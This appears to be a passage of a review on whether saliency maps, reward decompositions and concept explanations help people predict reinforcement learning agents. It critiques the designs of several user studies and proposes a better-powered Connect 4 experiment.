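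The averages don't show how much the results differed between clips. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some dots. Of the people with screenshots, 75% predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, 60% predicted down, which was correct. The maps seem to have helped here because the agent gave the cherry less weight than a person would. They also helped on one other clip, while the screenshots helped on a third. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but someone supervising an agent doesn't know beforehand whether maps will help in the next situation.

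Participants even had trouble telling whether a set of maps came from a given clip. They were right in 61.0% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so more practice might have improved their forecasts too.

### Adding maps to clips of the agent

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps add anything once people have watched the agent. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one on the ordinary score, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with a large extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

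The 133 participants watched short, five-clip video summaries of the agents. For some people, the clips came from randomly chosen moments. For others, an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked varied moments when the choice of action mattered most, judged by the gap between the values of different actions. Half of the people in each group also saw saliency maps laid over the videos.

Participants chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for objects on the researchers' list and lost points for others. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of appropriate trust. It is closer to picking out a flawed agent than to calibrated trust, because participants judged which agent was better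 overall, not when to rely on an agent.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for choosing important objects | Better agent picked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 1.6 |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | about 2.0 |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 2.1 |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | about 2.1 |

Someone guessing would pick the better agent 1.5 times out of three on average. Saliency maps made no significant difference in either task. They came closest to a significant benefit when people chose between agents after watching random moments (one-sided p = 0.062). In the object task with the same clips, the score with maps was about half the score without them. The reported p-value of 0.965 is for a test of whether maps help. A test for harm would give about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07, so the maps may have confused people.

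Choosing better moments to show mattered more than adding saliency maps. Any study that explains single decisions also has to choose which ones to show, whatever kind of explanation it uses. If those decisions are unusually revealing, people may learn much more from the examples than from the explanations.

In a short summary of the same study, Huber and colleagues report that most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Highlights that move with a video are hard to follow, and it is unclear what they imply. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Huber and colleagues point out that a highlighted region in a photograph only has to show what the classifier recognised, whereas with a learning agent the viewer also has to infer how a highlighted region affects a long-term strategy.

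People who saw the saliency maps together with the important moments did describe the agents' strategies somewhat better in writing, although this was only a trend. For example, they were more likely to realise that the agent used Pac-Man's own position as a main source of information.

### When a bright spot supports the wrong story

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* examined the conclusions researchers draw from saliency maps and had no human participants. Of the 46 published claims it collected, 40 used a map to propose an explanation of what an agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The paper then tested three such explanations by changing the game and making new maps.

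In Breakout, the saliency map is often bright around a gap in the wall of bricks, but the brightness depends on where the gap is and not just on there being one. Shifting the bricks sideways made the gap brighter in some places and dimmer in others. If the agent had learned to aim the ball through such "tunnels", as a popular explanation holds, the bright area should have followed the gap when it moved.

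In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the score display. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the map highlighted the display about as brightly each time. The agent evidently used the score, but the maps gave little indication of how much reward it would lose under each change.

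The last explanation was that the Amidar agent pays more attention to enemies when they are near the player. Enemies near the player seemed brighter to people viewing the saliency maps. But when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the enemies' brightness did not change consistently.

These tests are strong evidence against reading a concept into a saliency map after watching a few games, but weaker evidence about whether the maps help people predict what an agent will do. In the Breakout test, the researchers measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at a tunnel in its new position. But someone who accepted the tunnel explanation would predict the same behaviour for every tunnel, and the original map gave no good reason to expect that.

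The paper concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring but should not serve as explanations by themselves. This fits Greydanus and colleagues' study, in which participants successfully spotted the agent that read hints off the screen. They only had to see that the agent was looking at some odd dots, whereas the supposed explanation in Breakout was about what the agent was trying to do with what it looked at.

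### Maps and reward bars in the same experiment

Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward decompositions. Their agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with an object in each of the four corners, and each turn it had to attack one of these objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The reward bars split the expected score of each attack into six kinds, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts.

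The 124 participants had never studied AI. One group saw only what the agent did, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. After 14 decisions, everyone described in writing how the agent chose its actions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). If the groups were about the same size, the difference was roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Pooling the groups gives a benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations for seeing reward bars (p = 0.012) and about 0.3 for seeing maps (p = 0.086). These two estimates are too close and too uncertain to show that bars help more than maps.

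The scoring somewhat favoured participants who saw the reward bars. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, lists four main ideas that earned credit. One was that the agent acts to maximise its score, and mentioning its *future* score earned a little extra. The researchers had introduced the bars to participants as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. Some of them may have worked this out from the agent's choices, but the instructions came close to stating it.

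More impressively, the only eight people who noticed one flaw in the agent had all seen the reward bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit allies, and its predictions still reflected that risk after the random actions had stopped. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently near the end of its life, 10 had seen saliency maps, but about half of all participants saw maps, so that split could easily be chance.

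### Better descriptions, but no better forecasts

The same participants also forecast each of the 14 attacks before seeing its explanation. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's forecasts improved over time, though differences in difficulty between decisions could have hidden learning.

Accuracy depended mostly on which decision people were predicting. For four decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. For two others, the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. For one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, but some people who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars got it right by considering the agent's attention to its own health together with the reward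 it could gain.

At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People without explanations often used a simple rule that happened to work, such as attacking the weakest enemy. Some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone, and the group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues report that the combination was disproportionately mentally demanding.

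The researchers preferred to examine individual decisions because they thought an average would cancel out real effects in opposite directions. That is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but with 14 decisions and four groups, some striking patterns will turn up by chance. An overall result would also matter to anyone who has to supervise the agent through both easy and difficult decisions. The study does give good evidence that the same explanations can improve people's descriptions of an agent without improving their forecasts.

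### Which reward does the agent prefer?

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports clearer benefits for reward bars, but on a different question, one close to goal identification. Participants saw several agents and, for each pair of rewards, said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

One experiment had 127 participants and used agents driving on a simulated motorway. One of these, the "Good Citizen", earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. The other experiment had 159 participants and used Ms. Pac-Man agents that differed in how much they valued ordinary pills, power pills and blue ghosts. In both experiments, participants saw either frequent or important situations, with or without reward bars.

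People who saw the bars ranked the agents' priorities more accurately in both games. In the motorway game, each group with bars scored higher than each group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018). In Ms. Pac-Man, the same four comparisons all had p < 0.001. If the Ms. Pac-Man groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person with bars would outscore a randomly chosen person without them roughly three times out of four or more.

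The advantage is large, even though people with bars saw only still images while those without them watched videos. But the bars display almost exactly the information needed to answer the question. If the bar for ordinary pills is the tallest in every situation, a participant need not think about the agent's behaviour to answer that it prioritises ordinary pills. The paper acknowledges that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

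The answer key for Ms. Pac-Man adds to this problem. The agents' rewards didn't translate directly into preferences, because the maze contains far more ordinary pills than power pills. The researchers therefore judged each agent's preferences from its actions and values over several full games. The bars show those values, so people who saw them had part of the evidence behind the answer key.

People had more trouble when an agent's preferences were close. The "Fast and Furious" driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People succeeded with this agent 55% of the time when they saw important situations with bars, 44% with frequent situations and bars, 26% with important situations alone and 18% with frequent situations alone. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts, adding bars to important situations made almost no difference, with 31% of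 people recognising the preference with bars and 30% without. If they were choosing among three answers, both groups did no better than guessing.

The paper contrasts these results with the weak results for saliency maps in the study by Huber and colleagues, who include three of its four authors. It argues that bars directly show what the agent expects to gain, while people have to infer from a map how a highlighted object affects the decision. This is plausible, but the two studies asked participants different questions. People with saliency maps had to identify important objects or the better player, and the maps didn't directly show either answer.

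### A concept map against ordinary saliency maps

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Concept-PPO, an agent that explains itself with a kind of labelled saliency map. It divides the screen into small patches, masks the patches that don't matter and links the rest to concepts such as "player", "ball" and "opponent", each shown in its own colour. To teach the agent these links, the researchers first trained a separate network on game screens that people had labelled.

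The agent's preference for action i comes from the concepts through a simple sum:

preference for i = γ₁β₁ᵢ + γ₂β₂ᵢ + …

Here γ₁ is the average attention that the patches give to the first concept, and β₁ᵢ is how strongly that concept favours action i. Ji and colleagues argue that the explanation is faithful because the γ values determine the action.

In this formula, however, the action depends only on the total attention each concept receives. The right move in Pong depends on where the ball is, and the agent plays almost perfectly, so the attention values must carry information about position that the label "ball" doesn't include. This is the same leakage problem as in the self-driving car. Someone who sees that the agent attends to the ball still can't tell from the label whether the paddle will go up or down.

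In the user study, thirty people watched videos from three Atari games, with explanations from Concept-PPO, two kinds of saliency map and a "relational" method that forms its own concepts. They said which objects they considered important, which ones each agent seemed to focus on, and which explanation they liked best. The study did not ask them to predict what the agents would do. More than 70% preferred Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% in BattleZone.

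Ji and colleagues also calculated the overlap between the objects that most people considered important and those that most people thought the agent focused on. They divided the number of objects on both lists by the number on either list, so 1 means perfect agreement. They give the scores for Concept-PPO, and the same rule applied to their published percentages gives these scores for the saliency maps:

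| Game | Map from gradients | Map from blurring | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| BattleZone | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

One of the ordinary saliency maps did as well as Concept-PPO in Pong, so the concepts had an advantage mainly in the games with more complicated screens.

The procedure also favoured Concept-PPO. The researchers showed participants the concepts this agent had learned to focus on, and the colour of each, before asking them what it focused on. They also asked participants to choose their favourite partly by how well it linked regions to predefined concepts, which an ordinary saliency map can't do. In BattleZone, 75% of participants considered the cross hair important, but it wasn't on the list of concepts the agent had learned to focus on, and only 20% said the agent focused on it.

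Agreement with people's own views is a questionable target for explanations meant to help people predict the agent. An explanation of the hint-reading Breakout agent should look strange, because the agent's attention was strange. If training rewards a map for resembling what people expect, a good match may be better evidence of that training than of how the agent will behave.

### Which comparisons are direct?

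The table brings these results together with the main ones from earlier sections. "None" means that the comparison group saw no explanation.

| Study | Explanations compared | What the study measured | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | Concept sentence, saliency map | Own play: time to solve Sokoban | 48 | 44 seconds with concepts, 134 with maps |
| Das and colleagues, Connect 4 | Concept sentence, values of all moves, others | Own play: change in points per move | 75 | +0.215 with concepts, −0.104 with values |
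| Madumal and colleagues | Causal chain, none | Action forecast | 120 | 68% against 53% |
| *Distal Explanations* | Distal explanation, none | Action forecast | 90 | 60% against 38%, and 80% against 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short text from a decision tree, none | Action forecast with the text in view | 29 | Much better with the text |
| Vamshi and Yang | Prototypes, none | Failure forecast | 50 | More alert to failures in altered scenes |
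| Kenny and colleagues, *Nature* version | Concepts, speed and steering | Forecast of the car's behaviour | 99 | Better with concepts |
| Shefin and colleagues | Graph with English labels, two values | Forecasts and reasons combined | 270 in all | 60% against 48%, and 74% against 69% |
| Iyer and colleagues | Saliency map, screenshot | Action forecast with the map in view | 40 | 58.0% against 56.5% |
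| Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency map, none | Picking out a flawed agent | 31 | 58.1% after the maps, 35.5% before |
| Huber and colleagues | Clips with and without saliency maps | Important objects; better agent | 133 | No significant difference |
| Anderson and colleagues | Saliency map, reward bars, both, none | Description; action forecast | 124 | Both beat none on description; no general gain in forecasts |
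| *Integrating Policy Summaries* | Clips or images with and without reward bars | Ranking the agent's priorities | 127 and 159 | Better with bars in both games |
| Towers and colleagues | Clips, future rewards, next action, saliency map | Goal identification | 100 | 53.0%, 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% |
| Ji and colleagues | Concept map, saliency maps, relational method | Perceived focus; preference | 30 | More than 70% preferred concepts |

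Two of these studies compare concepts directly with saliency maps. The Sokoban test measured people's own play, and the Concept-PPO study measured perceptions and preferences. Anderson and colleagues compare saliency maps with reward bars. No study in the table directly compares concepts with either saliency maps or reward bars on predictions of the agent's next action alone.

Percentages from different studies can't replace a direct comparison of concepts and saliency maps. Causal chains cut the errors that people made without an explanation by 32% in StarCraft, while the saliency maps of Iyer and colleagues cut the errors that people made with screenshots by about 3% in Pac-Man. But the two groups predicted different agents in different games, and the StarCraft group had studied the explanations beforehand, while the Pac-Man group could see them while predicting. At best, the figures are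 a reason to expect that concepts would do better in a direct test.

Experiments that randomly assign people to concept explanations or reward decompositions are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. One group in the Connect 4 study saw something similar to a decomposition, the value of every move, but those values were not split by kind of reward. The study by Shefin and colleagues comes closer. It showed people two numbers, expected reward and expected safety penalties, which amount to a simple decomposition. People did better with the English-labelled graph than with these numbers. However, the graph covered the agent's behaviour in many situations while the numbers described one moment, so people may have done better because of the wider view and not the concepts.

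The result of a direct test would depend heavily on whether people could see the explanation while they predicted. An agent like the one in Anderson and colleagues' study always takes the action with the highest total value, so people who can see the reward bars for every action can predict its choice correctly by adding up the bars for each one. Without the bars, they would have to remember how the agent weighs the rewards against each other and estimate those rewards in a new situation. A concept sentence may well be easier to apply then.

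## What weakens these experiments, and what would a better one look like?

Many of the explanations in these studies contain the answer to the test, and very few studies include a group that reads irrelevant or wrong explanations. The groups are also often too small to detect anything but a large effect. An online experiment that avoids most of these faults would cost about £7,000 in payments to participants.

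### Explanations that give away the answer

In a fair test, all groups know the same amount about the task and differ only in what they could learn about the agent. Several studies did not meet this standard. In the Sokoban test, one group read the rule they had just broken, while the other saw a picture. The sentences in the Connect 4 study by Das and colleagues named the moves that earned points, and the reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries* nearly showed participants the ranking they had to give.

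Zhang and colleagues told people to base their predictions on the explanation. They also always asked for a prediction without the explanation first, then asked about the same case again with it, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A second look can't explain why one kind of explanation helped more than another, but it does affect the comparison between having an explanation and having none.

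Gyevnar and Towers note that some displays have to show the agent's next action. Researchers can still test these displays fairly by showing them only during participants' training. They can also give the explanations and test questions to people who have never seen the agent. If those people do well, the test mostly measures how well participants can read the explanations.

### Testing people on what they have just seen

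Iyer and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *CausalXRL* all left the explanation in view while people made their predictions, so their results don't show what people had learned about the agent.

Some studies of other kinds of explanation properly separate the explanation phase from the test phase. In *RACCER* (2023), people saw ten situations with the agent's action and examples of when it would have acted differently, then predicted its action in ten situations without explanations. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used nine explained examples, followed by a test without explanations. However, *RACCER* only compared two explanation methods with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

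These studies also usually test people within minutes of training them. The whole Connect 4 study took 20 minutes on average, but a safety driver has to remember an agent's weaknesses for weeks.

### The researchers set the exam

Das and colleagues chose the Connect 4 concepts, wrote the rules that matched them to moves and set the points that participants earned. Vamshi and Yang chose 20 driving scenes, and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so people could do well by distrusting anything odd. Choices like these can favour the new method even if nobody intends any bias, because its designers know best what it explains well.

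Researchers can take simple precautions, such as having people outside the team supply the concepts, as students did for Sokoban. They can also use a rule written in advance to draw the test situations at random from recordings of the agent. If participants predict what the agent will do, researchers can check the answers against its behaviour instead of inventing a score.

### Agents that behave too sensibly

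If an agent makes the sensible move in 90% of the test positions, a person who knows the game but nothing about the agent can get 90% right by predicting that move every time. An explanation that teaches people half of what they are missing would raise their accuracy to 95%, which is one extra correct answer on a 20-question test. If the agent makes the sensible move in only half of the positions, learning half of what they are missing would raise their accuracy from 50% to 75%, which is five extra correct answers.

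The Connect 4 expert, the StarCraft agents and AlphaZero all played to win, so knowing the game helped people a lot in predicting their moves. Towers and colleagues avoided this problem by including an agent that tried to lose a life. Olson and colleagues used an agent that couldn't see its own ship, and Singh and colleagues used coffee-making agents that broke down when their surroundings changed. Agents like these are better for a forecasting study, as long as the researchers report ordinary and peculiar situations separately, because a test full of peculiar situations exaggerates how much an explanation would help in everyday use.

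### Irrelevant explanations as a control

People who receive an explanation may try harder or look at the screen for longer. A *placebo* explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no new information, helps separate these effects from the effect of the content. The online test of the self-driving car came close to using one by giving the control group a generic explanation, but most studies in this field compare an explanation with no explanation or with another method.

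In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people chose the age at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension. After each practice case, one group read a useful reason, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and a third group read no explanation. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

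| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful reason | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |

People with useful reasons made smaller errors than people with placebos (p = 0.0025), but both groups were about equally satisfied with the program. The paper also reports that the placebo group's performance was equivalent to that of the group with no explanation. But it counted any difference under half a year as equivalent, and the group with useful reasons outperformed the group with no explanation by only 0.35 years.

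Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ran a similar test with chess concepts. One group read sentences such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a placebo group read "This move is the most advantageous". On later puzzles without help, the group that had read about forks and pins scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but not significantly higher than people who had read no explanations.

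In both experiments, the placebo group had the worst average in the final test. It did only slightly worse than the group with no explanation, and the differences could be due to chance, but empty text may also distract people or make them overconfident. A study that compares concept-based explanations only with a placebo could therefore make the explanations look more helpful than they are, so it also needs a group that gets no explanation.

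A good placebo requires as much effort from participants as the treatment. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether AI-written personal scenarios make policy risks feel closer, and its placebo group used the same writing tool to imagine an unrelated event, such as meeting a celebrity. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) used a subtler control. Its explanations contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make, while the control version contrasts it with a random alternative.

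### What happens when the explanation is wrong?

Nearly all of these studies treat the explanation as correct. If people predict the agent's behavior equally well with wrong explanations, the benefit can't come from information about the agent. If wrong explanations make people's predictions much worse, even a method with a modest error rate could be dangerous.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to explanations of different accuracy. Participants saw wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that it partly covered the wrong place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves, still with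 highlights but without feedback.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so highlights that were 70% right were nearly useless. Yet 40% of the people who saw them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect highlights. The experiment had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help.

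Wrong explanations may well do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on image classifiers in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments, on birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which wrong explanations hurt people's performance. Those experiments measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, not whether they could predict the AI.

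These results come from classifiers and puzzles. Experiments that randomly assign some people to see wrong concepts for a reinforcement learning agent are hard to find, although two studies came close by accident. In the search-and-rescue study, some explanations contained false statements, and participants' judgements of whether an explanation was accurate were not significantly related to whether it was. People therefore can't be relied on to spot such mistakes.

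In the Connect 4 study, people learned about as much from the error-prone network's sentences as from the hand-written rules, but the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 points per move in favour of the network to 0.24 in favour of the rules. The network's errors may therefore not have reduced learning at all, or may have reduced it by nearly as much as the sentences improved it.

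Researchers need a *non-inferiority test* to claim that a few errors in an explanation do no harm. They decide in advance how large a drop in prediction accuracy would matter, then check whether the data rule out a drop that large. Baer and colleagues set the limit at ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. Highlights that were 85% right failed this test but weren't significantly worse than perfect ones, so the comparison was inconclusive.

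### How many people are enough?

For two groups of n people each, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = √(15.7/n) standard deviations.

With n people in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the usual threshold plus 0.84 to allow for chance variation. Each group therefore needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the true difference in standard deviations and 15.7 is twice the square of 2.8.

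| People per group | Smallest detectable difference | A study of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.02 | Das and colleagues |
| 25 | 0.79 | Vamshi and Yang |
| 30 | 0.72 | Madumal and colleagues |
| 63 | 0.50 | *Beyond Satisfaction* |
| 300 | 0.23 | *The As-If Machine* |

A difference of one standard deviation is very large. The average person in one group does better than about 84% of the people in the other. Das and colleagues also rightly corrected for comparing five groups, but this raises the smallest detectable difference to about 1.3 standard deviations.

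Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. Suppose an explanation's true benefit is half a standard deviation. A study with 15 people per group has only about a one in four chance of a significant result. The measured difference must be at least 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the explanation overstates its benefit by at least half.

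The formula requires a guess about how much people's scores vary, and explanations can change that variation. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, but it was 24 with perfect highlights because some people worked out the rule and others stayed near chance. This made their comparison of perfect and slightly wrong highlights less sensitive than planned. A small pilot of the best explanation would give a better estimate.

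### Many answers from the same person

Researchers sometimes count every answer as a separate piece of evidence. But a person who is good at forecasting tends to be good on every question, so the tenth answer from one person adds less than the first answer from someone new. If N people each answer m questions and the correlation between any two of a person's answers is ρ, they provide about as much information as

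N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 25 people, 20 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 500/4.8, or about 104.

An analysis that treats the 500 answers as independent makes the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. If two such groups don't really differ, it will produce a significant difference about 37% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest solution is to calculate one score per person and compare the scores.

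Asking each person more questions soon stops helping. If the same 25 people answered 100 questions each, they would provide the equivalent of 120 independent answers, while 50 people answering 20 questions each would provide 208. Towers and colleagues asked too few questions, only four per explanation. They say they would ask more next time and add attention checks.

A study can also use too few situations. If everyone judges the same ten failures, the results may depend on peculiarities of those ten, however many people take part. Drawing a different set for each participant from a large pool avoids this.

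### Many comparisons and missing people

If a study makes ten independent comparisons and none of the differences is real, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can correct for this with a stricter significance level, or commit to a few comparisons before they see the data. Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons in advance and applied no correction because, they argued, each answered a separate question. That argument is debatable, since they combined the answers into one account of a threshold. However, their clear results would all remain significant if the significance level were divided by five.

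Excluding people after they have seen an explanation, as happened in the Sokoban test, can make a helpful explanation look harmful. For example, two groups might each have 20 strong players and 10 weak ones, with the strong players scoring 14 in both groups. Without an explanation, the weak players never finish, so the researchers drop them and the group averages 14. With an explanation, the weak players finish with a score of 8, so the group averages 12.

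The chess study is open to this kind of distortion. Shymanski and colleagues dropped test puzzles that people left unfinished, took more than five minutes over or made more than ten mistakes on. This removed 9 of 29 people without explanations, 6 of 31 with placebos and 12 of 37 with concepts. They intended to keep only genuine attempts, but the explanations may have affected who finished. Baer and colleagues reduced this risk by doing their main screening before assigning anyone to a group, when they turned away people who failed a comprehension check.

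### The case for small, simple studies

Most explanation methods are never tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main finding in its title. User studies are more common in reinforcement learning, but Towers and colleagues cite a survey that found them in only 16 of 74 papers. It would be a pity if stricter standards led researchers to skip user studies altogether.

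Simple tasks are also defensible. Baer and colleagues argue that predicting an AI's decisions is a minimal requirement. An explanation that can't help people do that in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them make decisions in a messier one. A test with a dozen participants can show that nobody understands the display, and it is better to learn this before running a large trial.

Cost is a good excuse in some settings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that user studies tend to come late in development because they are expensive, and it would be hard to recruit 60 chess grandmasters or safety drivers. The excuse is weaker for online studies with ordinary participants. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total.

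Small studies are most useful when other researchers can combine them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey that found limited rigour in many user studies, calls for standard reporting guidelines and validated measures. If every small study reported its exact questions, its base rate, and the average and spread for each group, researchers could pool ten of them to answer questions that none could answer alone. A small study can't support a general claim that a method improves people's understanding.

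### A better experiment

Suppose researchers train a Connect 4 agent that rates each column using a short list of concepts and estimates each kind of reward separately. They deliberately train its threat detector without examples of vertical threats, so the agent blocks three yellow pieces side by side but misses three stacked vertically. They then run the agent on many positions to check that it makes this mistake consistently.

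In the training phase, everyone watches the same 12 moves, and the agent never makes a visible mistake. A few of the positions contain a vertical threat, but the agent blocks it by luck, because the same column also gives red three in a row. Participants can't discover the flaw just by watching. The researchers randomly assign them to six groups, which see different things alongside a lucky block in column 2:

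| Group | What participants see with the move |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing else |
| Irrelevant text | "Plays column 2, which is one of the seven columns on the board" |
| Correct concepts | "Plays column 2 because it makes three in a row for red" |
| Wrong concepts | "Plays column 2 because it blocks the opponent from a win" |
| Saliency map | The board, with yellow's stack left dim |
| Reward decomposition | Bars for each column, with almost no expected reward for blocking |

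The wrong sentence is true of the board, since the move does block yellow, but false about the agent. Baer and colleagues suggest separating these two kinds of correctness in future work. If both concept groups forecast equally well, people learned about the game from the sentences rather than about the agent. The correct sentence, the map and the bars all contain a clue to the flaw, so comparing them is fair. The study by Anderson and colleagues is a precedent for this part of the design.

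In the test phase, participants see 20 new positions in which yellow threatens to win, with no explanations. Half are ordinary boards, and half contain grey blocks that neither the participants nor the agent has met before:

| | Agent blocks the threat | Agent misses the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | 5 | 5 |
| Board with grey blocks | 5 | 5 |

In the proposed experiment, each participant's positions would come from a pool of about 200. Distrusting everything unfamiliar would work no better than guessing, unlike in the Car Racing study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used the same principle in a fact-checking study, which varied whether the AI was correct separately from how certain it was.

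For each position, participants give the probability that the agent will miss the threat. Their score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the agent misses and 0 if it blocks. Lower is better, and people do best by giving their honest estimate. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent misses and 0.64 if it blocks. Participants know in advance that the agent misses half of the threats, so the base-rate benchmark is to answer 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Someone who puts 80% on the correct outcome in 16 of the 20 positions, and 80% on the wrong one in the other four, scores 0.16.

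Participants also predict which column the agent will play, and the researchers compare that prediction with the column it plays most often. A week later, everyone returns for 20 more positions. At the end of that session, the researchers could show the explanations again for a few moves, without naming the column, to measure how much seeing them helps. The researchers should then tell the group with wrong concepts what was wrong.

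Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register the main outcome, the exclusion rules and five comparisons, one between correct concepts and each of the other groups. Dividing the 5% significance level by five changes the 15.7 in the formula to about 23.4. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then requires 94 people per group. If 15% don't return for the second session, the researchers need to recruit about 110 per group, or 660 in all. At £5 per session, the rate that Towers and colleagues paid, the two sessions would cost £6,600 before the recruitment website's fees. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 260 people per group and cost nearly three times as much.
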